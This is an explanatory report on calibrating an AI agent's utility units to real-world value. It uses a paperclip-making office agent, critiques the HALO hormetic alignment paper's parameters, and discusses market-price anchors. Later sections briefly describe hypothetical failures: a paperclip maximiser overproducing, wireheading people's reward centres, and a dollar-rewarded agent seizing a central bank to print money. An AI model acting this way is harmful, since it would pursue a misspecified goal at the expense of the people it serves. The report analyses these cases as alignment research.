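# Calibrating an AI agent's utility units to the real-world value of a good

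## What a utility unit is and when its size matters

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that an agent ranks higher. Economists use utility functions to describe people's choices, and engineers use them to direct artificial agents. *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Naudé, 2023) counts reward functions, loss functions and preference orderings among the equivalents of utility functions in AI systems. The numbers are measured in utility units, which have no size of their own. Anyone can check a paperclip's weight in grams, but its value in utility units is undefined until someone ties the scale to something outside it. Calibration fixes the unit and the curve of a utility function so that its values match the worth of real goods. It needs an anchor, which is a good, a sum of money or an outcome whose known worth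 fixes the unit.

A simple case is an AI agent that runs a small machine in an office and decides how many paperclips to make for the staff. *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) modelled an agent of this kind and required its values to "match the utility of a paperclip in real life". Meeting that requirement first means knowing which features of a utility function can match anything.

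### Total and marginal utility

Total utility is the benefit of a whole stock of a good. Marginal utility is the utility added by one more unit, given how much there already is. In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Marshall gave the usual law connecting them, that total utility rises more slowly than the stock, so each additional unit is worth less than the one before.

Henry and colleagues picture an office worker for whom the ideal number of paperclips is five. Further clips serve no purpose and take up storage. Suppose that *n* clips have a total utility of 10*n* − *n*². (The utility figures for the office, here and below, are illustrative and come from no source.) The first clip adds 9 units, the next four add 7, 5, 3 and 1, and the total reaches 25 at five clips. A sixth clip subtracts 1, so an agent that maximises total utility stops at five.

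### The free zero and the free unit

An agent that faces risk needs to know how much better one option is than another (cardinal information), not just which is better (ordinal information). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) demonstrates this with two even gambles, one between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 and the other between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first looks better because it averages 3 and the second averages 2.5. But an ordinal scale allows any renumbering that keeps the outcomes in the same order, so the 5 could just as well be a 10. The second gamble would then average 5 and look better.

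John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who set out the modern theory of expected utility in 1944, used gambles to construct a cardinal scale. In the Encyclopedia's example, a traveller likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok more and Cardiff most. Suppose she is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok is then three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her utility scale. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75; if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4. Each number in the second set is four times the corresponding number in the first, plus one, and both sets represent the same preferences.

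The general result takes one line. Replace a cardinal utility function *U* by *aU* + *b*, with *a* above 0. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability, and since the probabilities add up to 1, the new expected utility is

E[*aU* + *b*] = *a* E[*U*] + *b*.

Multiplying every option's score by the same positive number and adding the same constant doesn't change which option scores highest. Denti (2015) proves the converse in *Expected Utility*: two utility functions whose expectations represent the same preferences can differ only by such a multiplication and addition. Preferences therefore determine a utility function except for its zero and its unit, which can be chosen freely.

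The unit of length is conventional, but its zero is not. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that an arm four times as long as a pencil in centimetres is also four times as long in inches. Everyday temperature scales have a conventional zero as well as a conventional degree, and utility scales are like them. On such a scale, it makes no sense to call one outcome twice as good as another, but one *improvement* can be twice as large as another.

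The zero of a utility scale can be set anywhere, but it is easy to make a mistake when moving it. *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations* (Liron, 2016) gives vanilla ice cream a utility of 3 and chocolate 8, so a 50% chance of chocolate (worth 4) is better than a certain vanilla. Adding 4 to both seems to reverse this, with the certain vanilla at 7 and the gamble at 6. One of Liron's readers pointed out that the gamble can also end in no ice cream, and that this outcome's utility must rise too, from 0 to 4. The gamble is then worth 8 and is still better. The same mistake for the paperclip agent would be to add a constant to each clip instead of to each outcome. Adding 2 units per clip changes the total to 12*n* − *n*², and the agent makes six clips instead of five.

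People have long disputed what a utility scale built from gambles measures. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, recalls that Leonard Savage warned against confusing this kind of utility with the older notion of utility in riskless situations, and that Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". The distinction matters in practice here. If a worker turns down a gamble on ten clips, the later clips may be of little use or the worker may dislike gambling, and the resulting curve does not separate the two explanations.

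### When a second term enters the sum

If we multiply the paperclip utilities by 1,000, five clips have a utility of 25,000, four or six clips have a utility of 24,000, and the agent still makes five. As long as clips are its only goal, no experiment on its behaviour could detect the change.

Now give each clip a cost of 4 units for wire and electricity, on the scale the agent started with.

| Clips made | Total utility | Marginal utility | Total minus cost | 1,000 × total, minus cost |
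|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 8,996 |
| 2 | 16 | 7 | 8 | 15,992 |
| 3 | 21 | 5 | **9** | 20,988 |
| 4 | 24 | 3 | 8 | 23,984 |
| 5 | 25 | 1 | 5 | **24,980** |
| 6 | 24 | −1 | 0 | 23,976 |

With the original unit, the agent makes three clips, because the fourth adds 3 and costs 4. With the inflated unit it makes five, because the cost is negligible next to the utility of each clip. If the clip utilities are divided by 1,000 instead, it makes none, since even the first clip adds only 0.009 and costs 4. The three versions of the agent behave very differently even though they have identical preferences over paperclips alone.

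Suppose the agent also values a heated office, at 1,000 units for the afternoon, and the clip machine can run only with the heating off. Five paperclips are worth 25 units, so the agent leaves the heating on. After the multiplication they are worth 25,000 units, so it turns the heating off to make them, even though the staff will be cold.

Naudé writes the general case as an agent that maximises the expected value of *U* − *C*, where *C* stands for the costs or benefits that its decision brings to others, and calls taking account of such consequences a formidable problem. Part of the difficulty is that subtracting *C* from *U* requires both to be in the same unit, and the theory of a single agent's preferences over its own goal doesn't supply one. Only their relative scale matters, though. If the values of clips and cost are both multiplied by a thousand, the agent's choice returns to three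 clips. Calibration therefore has to get the exchange rate right, which is how many units of one good the agent treats as equal to a given amount of another.

### Money and the point where a buyer stops

Money is the obvious candidate for a common measure because people already trade it for nearly everything. Willingness to pay is the most money someone would give up to obtain a good or an improvement. Researchers can measure it in several ways, each with its own problems. In Marshall's example, a buyer might give 10 shillings for a single pound of tea rather than go without for a year, but when tea is 2 shillings a pound, he buys ten pounds and no more. The 2-shilling price therefore measures the utility of the tenth pound to him but understates the utility of the first.

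Converting money into utility units requires the marginal utility of money, which is the utility that one more dollar brings. Marshall argued that it is fixed for a person whose means don't change, so the highest prices that person would pay for two goods are in the same ratio as the goods' utilities. It falls as people get richer. If twopence is the most that a poorer clerk and a richer clerk would each pay for a ride, the poorer clerk's ride has the greater utility.

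The rule for dividing a budget follows from an argument about regret. Marshall imagines a housewife with a limited supply of yarn for socks and vests. If the last bundle did more good as socks than as vests, she should have knitted fewer vests. She has it right only when the last bundle does equal good in both uses. With money the comparison runs per dollar. Let MU₁ and MU₂ be the marginal utilities of two goods and *p*₁ and *p*₂ their prices. A dollar buys 1/*p*₁ of a unit of good 1 and so brings MU₁/*p*₁ in utility. If that exceeds MU₂/*p*₂, the buyer gains by moving a dollar from good 2 to good 1, and marginal utility falls on the side that grows and rises on the side that shrinks. The gain from moving money runs out when

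MU₁/*p*₁ = MU₂/*p*₂ = λ,

where λ is the marginal utility of money. Fisher, in *Mathematical investigations in the theory of value and prices*, has the same relation in the form MU = λ × *p*, for the last small amount bought, and comments: "This equation is fundamental."

Suppose the office agent also buys stationery, with $21 to spend. A box of paperclips costs $2, and successive boxes add 20, 16, 12, 8 and 4 units, with nothing for a sixth. A ream of paper costs $5, and successive reams add 60, 45, 30 and 15. Per dollar, the boxes add 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 units, and the reams add 12, 9, 6 and 3. The agent always buys the item that adds the most units per dollar, so it spends the $21 on three boxes and three reams. The last box and the last ream each add 6 units per dollar, so λ is 6. (The equality is only approximate with whole boxes, since the next dollars would add only 4 units each. Smaller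 quantities would close the gap.) With $2 more, the agent would buy a fourth box and λ would fall to 4, which illustrates Marshall's point about riches.

The agent's willingness to pay for a small purchase is its marginal utility divided by λ. The third box is worth 12/6 = $2, exactly its price, and the first is worth 20/6, or about $3.33. If every utility in the example is multiplied by 1,000, λ becomes 6,000, but the first box is still worth $3.33 and the agent's purchases stay the same. A sum of money can serve as an anchor because the arbitrary unit cancels. If only the paperclip values are multiplied by 1,000, the agent buys five boxes and two reams.

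### What a calibration has to fix

The examples so far have changed the size of the unit, but getting the unit right does not ensure that the curve of value over quantity is right. Suppose an agent correctly values the first clip at 9 units against a cost of 4, but also values every later clip at 9. Each clip nets 5 units, so the agent never stops making them. Changing the unit cannot fix this, because when value rises in a straight line with quantity, the agent makes either no clips or as many as it physically can.

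A utility curve can also get steeper as resources grow. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* contrasts concave agents, which value additional resources less the more they have, with convex agents, which want more the more they have. It describes most humans as concave. Its extreme case is an agent whose utility doubles with every added unit. If ruin counts as zero utility, such an agent would stake everything it owned on a 1-in-1,000 chance of ten more units, because ten doublings multiply its utility by 1,024. (These odds are this report's own illustration.) Changing the size of its utility unit would not make it more cautious.

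Calibration also depends on whose value the numbers should match, because an agent's unit and curve can both be excellent but represent the wrong person's values. The worker wants clips to hand, while the employer pays for the wire and the power. *Prospect Theory*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, raises the same issue for a medical diagnosis program that a company sells to a doctor. The program's advice might reflect the values of society, the company, the doctor or the patient, and these can differ a great deal.

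Henry and colleagues' model requires "plausible MU values", which could mean several things. The loosest meaning is that the values have the right order of magnitude. This is enough to rule out absurd trades but not to decide how much to produce. In the office example, clip values ten times too high would still leave the heating on, since 250 is well short of 1,000, but they would raise production from three clips to five. Values ten times too low would end production.

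In a stricter sense, calibration means giving a good's utility the right ratio to the utilities of other goods. Fisher defined such ratios exactly without using a unit of pleasure. A small amount of one good has *n* times the utility of a small amount of another if it has the same utility as *n* small amounts of some third good, while the other has the same utility as one, with the total stock of the third good the same in both comparisons. But a ratio holds only at stated quantities. The third box of clips and the third ream of paper have utilities of 12 and 30, the same ratio as their prices, while the first box and the first ream have utilities of 20 and 60. An agent that applied the price ratio everywhere would undervalue the first ream relative to the first box.

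The most testable meaning is agreement with observed choices, but those choices are incomplete evidence of value. Many utility functions fit a single shopping trip, because it shows only how the buyer valued a little more or less of each good at the point where they stopped buying. Trips at other prices rule out some of these functions, but choices still reveal people's motives rather than the benefits they receive. Marshall acknowledged that some desires come from habit or rivalry and others rest on expectations that are never fulfilled, but he said economists rely on the motive to act because they can't measure desire or satisfaction directly. People's choices also depend on where they start. *Prospect Theory* describes twins who are indifferent between a $10,000 raise and an extra day off each month, and toss a coin for the two jobs. Utility theory predicts that either twin would later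 swap jobs for a $500 bonus. Prospect theory predicts that both will refuse, because it holds that losses weigh about twice as much as gains. The textbook accepts that prospect theory predicts human decisions better but still builds its artificial agents on utility theory, arguing that a closer match to human choices need not make a better rule for a machine. Anyone fitting a paperclip agent to office workers' choices therefore has to decide whether the workers' reluctance to give up a clip they already own counts as part of the clip's value.

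## A paperclip agent with a built-in limit

Henry and colleagues built their agent's values from a psychological theory of how moods rise and fall, rather than fitting them to anyone's choices. They wanted the value of another paperclip to drop as clips accumulated and eventually turn negative. They were responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of the paperclip maximiser, an AI that has the sole goal of making paperclips and converts all matter into them, including living beings. For each repeatable action, their method, HALO (Hormetic ALignment via Opponent processes), gives an agent the rate or count at which the action does the most good and the rate or count beyond which it does more harm than good.

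### Pleasure and the reaction to it

In 1974, Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed opponent process theory, in which an emotional response has two phases. Someone who eats a sweet gets a short burst of pleasure, then a longer, weaker opposing reaction in which their mood dips and another sweet is less appealing. This reaction fades between sweets if they are eaten far apart, but if they are eaten in quick succession, the reactions add up and the person's mood settles below its normal level.

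Hormesis is a pattern in which small doses help and large doses harm. Henry and colleagues give coffee as one example, citing an analysis of 12 observational studies by Grosso and colleagues (2016) that found a lower risk of depression with up to 600 millilitres a day and a higher risk above that. Opponent processes can produce the same pattern in behaviour. An action that improves mood when done rarely can lower it when done often, because the slow opposing reactions accumulate.

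The value of a good also depends on how recently someone last had it. A second slice of pizza is worth more two hours after the first than two minutes after it. Henry and colleagues point to Hartmann (2006), who found that a round of golf is worth less to someone who has played recently and that its value recovers after a while. The simple formula for the office worker's clips, 10*n* − *n*², leaves out this recovery because it assumes that all the clips arrive at once. An agent that makes clips all day needs a utility function that includes it.

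Paperclips fit less obviously into a theory of mood. A sixth clip in a drawer is a nuisance because it takes up space, not because the first five were enjoyable. Henry and colleagues suggest only that a person's hedonic response could serve as an indirect measure of marginal utility. They support this with a brain-scan study by Motoki and colleagues, which found that pleasurable and useful products activate similar pathways in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward. This is evidence that the two kinds of value are correlated, but it doesn't give a rate for converting usefulness into pleasure.

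### From one clip to a mood curve

The equations come from pharmacology, where researchers model a drug's concentration in the body separately from its effect. Each clip counts as one dose. The dose drains through a chain of compartments, like water through leaky tanks, and with Henry and colleagues' default settings the first three equations are

d(dose)/d*t* = −dose

d*a*/d*t* = dose − 0.02*a*

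d*b*/d*t* = 0.02*a* − 0.004*b*,

with time in minutes. The concentration *a* drives the pleasant process and *b* drives the opposing one. Left to itself, *a* halves in about 35 minutes and *b* in just under three hours, so the reaction outlasts the pleasure.

Two more compartments turn the concentrations into effects through the Hill equation, a standard curve in pharmacology that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off:

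pleasant effect = *a*² / (1 + *a*²)

opposing effect = 3*b*² / (*E*² + *b*²).

*E* is the paper's EC50b parameter, the concentration at which the opposing effect reaches half its maximum. The larger *E* is, the weaker the reaction to a given number of clips. The pleasant effect cannot exceed 1, and the opposing effect cannot exceed 3.

The sixth compartment is mood, *H*, measured in hedons above or below normal. Its input is the pleasant effect minus the opposing effect, and it fades at a rate *k*H, which Henry and colleagues set to 1. The utility of a clip is the area under this mood curve over time. The proper unit for that area is the hedon-minute, one hedon of pleasure lasting one minute, although the paper labels it in hedons.

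The agent's limit depends on the curved Hill equations, which make the pleasant effect stronger than the opposing effect at low concentrations and weaker at high ones. If effects were proportional to concentrations, a thousand clips would have a thousand times the utility of one.

### The steady-state formula

Suppose the agent makes *f* clips a minute for long enough that every compartment settles down. Inflow then equals outflow in each of them. Doses enter at a rate *f* and *a* drains at 0.02 a minute, so *a* settles at *f*/0.02, or 50*f*. The same flow continues into *b*, which drains five times more slowly and settles at *f*/0.004, or 250*f*. Putting these concentrations into the two effects gives the paper's equation 9, which with the default settings is

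*H* = (50*f*)² / (1 + (50*f*)²) − 3(250*f*)² / (*E*² + (250*f*)²).

For example, if *f* = 0.015 (one clip every 67 minutes) and *E* = 12.4, then *a* is 0.75 and *b* is 3.75. The pleasant effect is 0.36 and the opposing effect is 0.25, so mood is 0.11 hedons above normal. If the agent doubles its rate, the pleasant effect rises to 0.69, but the opposing effect more than triples to 0.80 and mood falls below normal.

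### A steady supply and a batch

Henry and colleagues set three requirements for the paperclip parameters. The marginal utilities should be plausible and match the utility of a real paperclip, the curve should peak at the rate or number of clips the office needs, and the limit should be low enough to prevent excessive production. To keep the search simple, they varied only *E*.

The imaginary office has ten employees and a moderate amount of paperwork. In the first scenario, the staff use clips steadily, at 0.015 a minute, or roughly one an hour. The paper reports that *E* = 9.2 puts the peak at this rate and the limit at about 0.025 a minute, or one clip every 40 minutes. In the second scenario, the workload sometimes surges and the staff need a batch of five. The paper reports that *E* = 12.4 puts the peak at five clips and the limit at 12. Once another clip would have negative marginal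 utility, the agent has to stop and wait for moods to recover. The analysis covers only the first batch.

The first of these results doesn't follow from equation 9 with the printed value of *E*. The table below gives steady moods for both values. (These figures, and the other recalculations in this section, do not appear in the paper.)

| Clips per minute | Minutes between clips | Mood with *E* = 9.2 | Mood with *E* = 12.4 |
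|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 200 | 0.004 | 0.029 |
| 0.010 | 100 | −0.006 | 0.083 |
| 0.015 | 67 | −0.067 | **0.109** |
| 0.020 | 50 | −0.184 | 0.080 |
| 0.025 | 40 | −0.338 | 0.002 |
| 0.030 | 33 | −0.505 | −0.111 |

With *E* at 9.2, the exact peak is 0.0060 clips a minute, or about one every two and three-quarter hours, and the limit is 0.0088. At the intended rate of 0.015, the staff would be worse off than with no clips. With *E* at 12.4, the value printed for the batch, the peak is 0.0150 and the limit is 0.0251, which match the reported results.

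The batch analysis also suggests that the two values of *E* were swapped. By default, the code published with the paper makes one clip every 50 minutes, or 0.02 a minute. If *E* is 12.4, this rate is sustainable, so every further clip adds to the total and there is no peak. If *E* is 9.2, simulating the batch gives a peak at five clips and a total of about zero at 12. Other spacings would change this result, so the steady-rate check is stronger evidence. Henry and colleagues published a journal version in *SN Computer Science* in October 2025, and both values are worth checking against it before anyone reuses them.

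The spacing also makes the agent slow to respond to a surge in paperwork, since five clips at 50-minute intervals take more than three hours to make. If the agent makes the whole batch at once, still with *E* at 9.2, the best number falls to two or three, and five clips leave the staff slightly worse off than none. The office still needs five clips, but in the model that many now counts as overindulgence.

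### The first clip and the last

The value of the first clip can be estimated directly from the equations. After one dose, *a* starts near 1 and decays as e^(−0.02*t*). The area under the pleasant effect is then

∫ e^(−0.04*t*) / (1 + e^(−0.04*t*)) d*t* = 25 ln 2 ≈ 17.3 hedon-minutes.

The opposing concentration is *b* = 1.25(e^(−0.004*t*) − e^(−0.02*t*)), which never exceeds 0.67. Since this is small next to *E*, the opposing effect is close to 3*b*²/*E*². The area under *b*² is about 104, so with *E* at 12.4 the opposing effect subtracts 3 × 104/153.8, or about 2.0 hedon-minutes. The difference is 15.3, or about 15.2 after accounting for the minute a dose takes to enter the system.

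The first clip is therefore worth about 15.2 hedon-minutes. Mood rises quickly to a little over 0.4 hedons, returns to normal after about two hours, and then stays less than 0.01 hedons below normal for the rest of the day. With *E* at 9.2, the opposing effect is larger and the clip is worth about 13.6 hedon-minutes. Counting only the first two hours would raise the original value from 15.2 to about 16.3, because it would leave out the later period of below-normal mood.

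In the batch, if *E* is 9.2 and the clips are 50 minutes apart, the first five add roughly 14, 13, 8, 4 and 1 hedon-minutes, and the sixth subtracts about 2. This is close to the pattern of 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 and −1 in the illustrative office. The total reaches about 39 hedon-minutes at five clips, and the next seven cancel it.

Marginal utility is zero at the peak, where one more clip neither helps nor harms, while total utility is zero at the limit, where the harm from later clips has cancelled the benefit of earlier ones. Henry and colleagues confuse the two in their steady-rate analysis, where they write that the marginal utility of new clips is zero at the limit. It is far below zero there. By the slope of equation 9 with *E* at 12.4, an extra clip at the limit lowers total utility by about 20 hedon-minutes, which is more than the first clip added. In their analysis of the batch, they correctly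 note that marginal utility is already negative at 12 clips.

Henry and colleagues call the limit a safety buffer that leaves the agent a margin of error while it aims for the peak. But an agent that treated every rate below the limit as equally good could make 0.024 clips a minute, 60% more than the staff want, and lose nearly all the benefit.

Marginal utility increases at first in equation 9, although Henry and colleagues describe HALO's constraints in the journal version's abstract as reflecting "the diminishing returns of repeated actions". Doubling the rate from 0.005 to 0.010 almost triples the benefit, from 0.029 to 0.083 hedons, because both effects depend on the square of a concentration while the concentration is low.

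The squares also make equation 9 unreliable for rare events. Its derivation treats separate clips as a constant flow, and a dose spread over a day has much less effect than the same dose taken at once. For one clip a day, equation 9 gives about 0.9 hedon-minutes per clip, while the paper's other method, simulating the clip as a single event, gives about 15, or roughly 17 times as much. The two methods roughly agree near the peak.

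### A curve without a unit

Henry and colleagues' equations give the agent a sensible production rate, but we can't tell from that rate whether the clips have the right value, as with the office agent that had no other goal. In HALO, the rate *k*H at which mood fades sets the utility unit. Halving it doubles every steady mood and every total but leaves the peak and the limit unchanged. Henry and colleagues noticed this and suggest using *k*H to distinguish actions that have the same limit but carry different amounts of risk and reward, though they left it at 1 for paperclips.

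The paper also defines potency, the hedonic utility of making a clip relative to other actions, and sets it to 1 "for simplicity". Even a measured value would not make potency a good way to compare paperclips with everything else, because in equation 9 it appears only multiplied by the production rate. Doubling potency halves the best rate but leaves the mood at that rate unchanged, as if the office had switched to clips twice the size.

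Only the first of the three requirements concerns the size of the values, and Henry and colleagues report no test of it. They chose paperclips as a starting case partly because the benefits, such as tidier papers, and the costs of production and storage are quantifiable, but none of those quantities enters the equations. The model uses no prices, survey responses or measured moods, and it has one mood curve for an office of ten people. A hot meal entered with the same default settings would also come out at 15 hedon-minutes. Putting a dollar figure on the clip would require a price for a hedon-minute as well.

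The other two requirements are easier to meet than they look. The target of 0.015 clips a minute is an assumption about the office, and Henry and colleagues adjusted *E* until the peak matched it. Because *E* is the only adjustable parameter, its value also sets the limit. If the office could tolerate a clip every 20 minutes, for example because it had a large cupboard, no value of *E* would give both that limit and the same peak. Fitting the two separately would require a second parameter and a reason, such as the cost of storage, for choosing its value.

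This matters more because HALO treats the paperclip as a seed for other values. The agent keeps a database of actions and their parameters. For a new action, it borrows the parameters of similar entries, or asks a person if it finds none. It then calculates the peak and the limit, and picks the action with the "optimal combination" of the two, for which the paper gives no formula. If the agent compares actions by the height of their peaks, any error in the relative size of the seed values will carry over to the actions that borrow from them. Henry and colleagues hope the method will ease the old problem of comparing different kinds of pleasure on one scale, but that would require the entries to share a unit.

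### Harm that levels off

The size of the values matters most in the disaster HALO is supposed to prevent. Henry and colleagues describe total utility as becoming increasingly negative at high volumes, and they say their method covers even the extreme case of mass extinction through overproduction. In equation 9, however, mood never falls below −2 hedons, because as *f* grows, the pleasant effect approaches 1 and the opposing effect approaches 3. Mood is already at −1.99 at one clip a minute, so an agent at that point would lose almost nothing more by making a million.

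An agent that cared only about the staff's mood would never get that far, since it would do best at the peak. But suppose the office can sell its clips, and each sale adds another 0.01 hedon-minutes to the agent's utility. At a million clips a minute, sales add 10,000 hedons, while the excess clips subtract only 2. The agent then does best by producing as many clips as it can.

An agent could avoid this by treating the limit as a fixed rule instead of adding up costs and benefits. Parts of the paper read this way. If an action's limit is zero, HALO prevents the agent from performing it, and Henry and colleagues propose setting limits low at first and raising them as trust in the values grows. A fixed rule would stop the million clips whatever they sold for, but it would only be as good as the assumption about how many clips the office needs.

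The floor also depends on the parameters. If the maximum pleasant effect were larger than the maximum opposing effect, mood at extreme rates would be above normal. Henry and colleagues warn that some settings produce a curve that never turns negative, and that a few produce one that dips below zero but becomes positive again at very high frequencies, which they say can lead to paperclip-maximiser scenarios. They recommend restricting the parameters to exclude both kinds of curve.

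### Measuring moods

Henry and colleagues acknowledge many of the weaknesses in the psychology. The steady-rate analysis assumes that the frequency never changes, but in real offices it does. The model assumes that the opposing process comes only from the pleasant one, and its assumptions about individual emotions haven't been fully validated. People in a group also affect each other's moods, so a small change can produce very different experiences in different people. They list the ethics of using pleasure as a proxy for human values among the open problems, and say that a fuller system would also need to consider social, economic, legal and ethical factors.

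Using pleasure as the target also risks wireheading. An agent tasked with maximising human pleasure could stimulate the reward centres of people's brains with electrodes. Setting the right number of hedons per paperclip would not prevent this, because the electrodes would really produce hedons.

To find the missing numbers, they propose ecological momentary assessment, in which researchers repeatedly ask people about their mood during everyday life. Combined with brain scans, this could show how quickly the pleasant and opposing processes fade. They note that little research has measured those rates. The 35 minutes and three hours in the paperclip model are therefore placeholders that real data could replace.

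Data of this kind would also help set the unit, provided that the same people rated different events on the same scale. If a coffee break raised mood twice as much as a chat with a colleague, and for just as long, its entry in the database should be twice as large. The ratings would not be in hedons, so researchers would still have to choose an event as the anchor. A paperclip would be a poor anchor because its effect on mood is probably too small to detect among everything else that happens in a day. Researchers would have to estimate its value from the time it saves or from what people will give up to have it.

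## From a market price to a value per unit

To put a dollar figure on the paperclip agent's values, we need a good with a known worth in both dollars and hedon-minutes. The first clip can be that anchor, because the mood model gives it about 15 hedon-minutes. But there are two obvious ways to price it, and they differ by a factor of 25. (The money figures for the office and its town, here and below, are illustrative and come from no source.)

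### Two anchors for one clip

Suppose a shop sells clips at 1 cent each. If the first clip is worth its price, a hedon-minute is worth 1/15 of a cent, or about 0.07 cents. Another way is to value the clip by what it does. If it saves a worker 30 seconds of sorting loose papers, and the worker's time costs $30 an hour, the clip is worth 25 cents and a hedon-minute is worth about 1.7 cents.

The agent needs this rate to compare clips with anything else it could do. Say it has time either to make a batch of five clips, which adds about 39 hedon-minutes, or to refill the printer, which is worth 50 cents to the office.

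| Anchor | First clip | One hedon-minute | Printer job | Five clips | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop price | 1 cent | 0.07 cents | 750 hedon-minutes | 39 hedon-minutes | Printer |
| Time saved | 25 cents | 1.7 cents | 30 hedon-minutes | 39 hedon-minutes | Clips |

The agent doesn't need an exact rate to choose well. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, tells analysts to calculate a switching value, which is the value at which a decision would change. Here it is 50/39, or about 1.3 cents per hedon-minute. If the true rate is 1.7 cents, overestimating it doesn't change the choice, but underestimating it by a quarter makes the agent wrongly choose the printer.

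### Price and the last clip

The shop-price anchor is wrong because it sets the first clip's value equal to its price. The five clips in the model's batch add roughly 14, 13, 8, 4 and 1 hedon-minutes. (The first adds 14 instead of 15 because the batch uses a stronger opposing reaction.) At 0.07 cents per hedon-minute, the second clip would be worth less than a cent, so the office would buy one clip at most, even though it wants five.

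Like Marshall's tea buyer, the office stops buying when the next unit is worth less than its price. If it buys five clips at 1 cent each, the fifth is worth at least 1 cent to it. That clip adds 1 hedon-minute, so a hedon-minute is worth at least 1 cent. This is consistent with the 1.7 cents from the time saved, so the two anchors agree once the price is matched to the right clip. The check is rough because marginal utility is close to zero at the fifth clip, where a small error in the curve changes the result a lot. If the fifth clip added only half a hedon-minute, the minimum would rise to 2 cents and the anchors would conflict again.

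At 1.7 cents per hedon-minute, the five clips are worth roughly 23, 22, 13, 7 and 2 cents, or about 65 cents in all after allowing for rounding. The office pays 5 cents for them, so its consumer surplus is about 60 cents. Consumer surplus is the most a buyer would pay for each unit, minus the price, added up over all the units. An agent that valued the clips by what the office spent on them would leave out more than nine tenths of their value.

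Real clips come in boxes, which makes the price even less informative. Someone buying a box of 100 for a dollar decides whether the whole box is worth a dollar. If they will use only ten of the clips, those ten must be worth at least 10 cents each on average, although the price per clip is still 1 cent.

Even so, the agent should not always count a first clip as 25 cents. HM Treasury asks analysts to value resources at their opportunity cost, which is the value of their next best use. If the agent makes clips, the opportunity cost is the 50-cent printer job. When the shop is open, the agent's batch saves the office only the 5 cents it would otherwise have spent there, so the agent should refill the printer. When the shop is closed and the drawer is empty, the batch adds the full 65 cents of value, so the agent should make it. The clips are equally useful in both cases, but the agent contributes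 less when the office can buy them.

The time-saved anchor also has weaknesses. Thirty seconds saved are worth 25 cents only if the worker uses them to do something of that value. The hourly figure should also be the full cost of employment, which HM Treasury takes to include pensions, national insurance and benefits as well as pay.

### Subtracting a cost twice

Henry and colleagues mention storage and production expenses when they explain why extra paperclips lose their value. This suggests that their utility curve shows a clip's benefit minus these costs. But their equations don't specify whether it does, and a designer who adds a separate cost term may subtract the same cost twice.

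Suppose the shop is closed and the agent's machine uses 2 cents' worth of wire and power per clip, or 1.2 hedon-minutes at the time-based rate. If the fifth clip's value of 1 hedon-minute already has this cost subtracted, the agent should make the clip. If the agent subtracts the cost again, it gets −0.2 hedon-minutes and mistakenly stops at four clips.

The anchor must also match the curve. If the curve is net of cost, the value of the time saved should be too. Subtracting the 2-cent cost from 25 cents leaves 23 cents for 15 hedon-minutes, or about 1.5 cents per hedon-minute. A shop price works even less well with a net curve, because buyers stop buying where net marginal utility reaches zero, so finding the rate would mean dividing the price by a number close to zero.

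### When price and value differ

Even for the right clip, the market price can differ from the value to society. HM Treasury starts from market prices, removes taxes and subsidies because they only move money between people and the government, and then lists several ways the result can still misrepresent that value.

A market price can leave out an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the sale. Suppose the clip machine's noise does 3 cents' worth of harm to the office next door for every clip. The fifth clip is worth 1.7 cents and costs the owner 1 cent, so the agent makes it, although its full cost is 4 cents. The fourth clip, worth 7 cents, is still justified. Adding the 3 cents to the agent's costs corrects the error. For greenhouse gases, HM Treasury multiplies the change in fuel use by the emissions per unit of fuel, then by a social value of carbon. The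 UK bases that value on the cost of cutting a tonne of emissions to meet its targets, not on the damage the tonne does.

Market power distorts prices in the other direction. If a single supplier charges 10 cents for a clip that takes 1 cent's worth of resources to supply, the office buys three and forgoes a fourth that it values at 7 cents. A clip costs the office 10 cents, but an agent meant to serve everyone would use too few clips if it counted the supplier's profit as a use of resources.

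Buyers can also be mistaken about what they are getting. HM Treasury describes a good's price as too low if the good is worse for people's wellbeing than they realise, because a higher price would discourage them from buying it. For calibration, the same price is too high, because it overstates the benefit. An agent calibrated to the sale price of an over-promoted gadget would overvalue the gadget, as its buyers did.

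Prices also depend on how much money buyers have. If two offices bid for the last box of clips, the richer one may win even though its staff would save less time. Economists can correct for this by giving more weight to a poorer person's dollar, but a market price doesn't include that correction.

Even without these problems, the market price overstates the value of a large increase in supply. Suppose a town buys 1,000 clips a day at 1 cent each, and the price falls steadily as supply grows, reaching zero at 2,000. An agent that supplies another 1,000 clips might value them at the old price, for a total of $10. But buyers value the first of the new clips at almost a cent and the last at nothing, so the 1,000 new clips are worth about $5 in total. The agent earns nothing from them because the price has fallen to zero. An agent that treats today's price as fixed may therefore expect to profit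 from making a million clips.

### Rewarding an agent in dollars

Making dollars the agent's goal, rather than using prices as evidence of value, creates a different kind of failure. An agent that maximises its dollar holdings could sell paperclips, but it could get far more by taking control of the central bank and issuing currency. Measuring its wealth in barrels of oil would not solve the problem, because the agent could found a bank and issue vouchers for far more barrels than it holds. A broader basket of goods is harder to counterfeit, but it can stop working as a measure when it includes something that is no longer for sale at any price, such as a new painting by Van Gogh.

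Adjusting for inflation removes only part of the incentive. Suppose an agent has $100, everyone else has $900 between them, and the agent prints another $9,000. If prices rise tenfold, in line with the amount of money, the agent's $9,100 buys what $910 bought before, and everyone else's $900 buys what $90 did. After adjusting for inflation, the agent has still gained $810, and everyone else has lost the same amount. HM Treasury calls a payment that brings no good or service in return an economic transfer and treats its cost and benefit as cancelling out, but an agent rewarded for its own wealth is rewarded for the benefit and not penalized for the cost to others.

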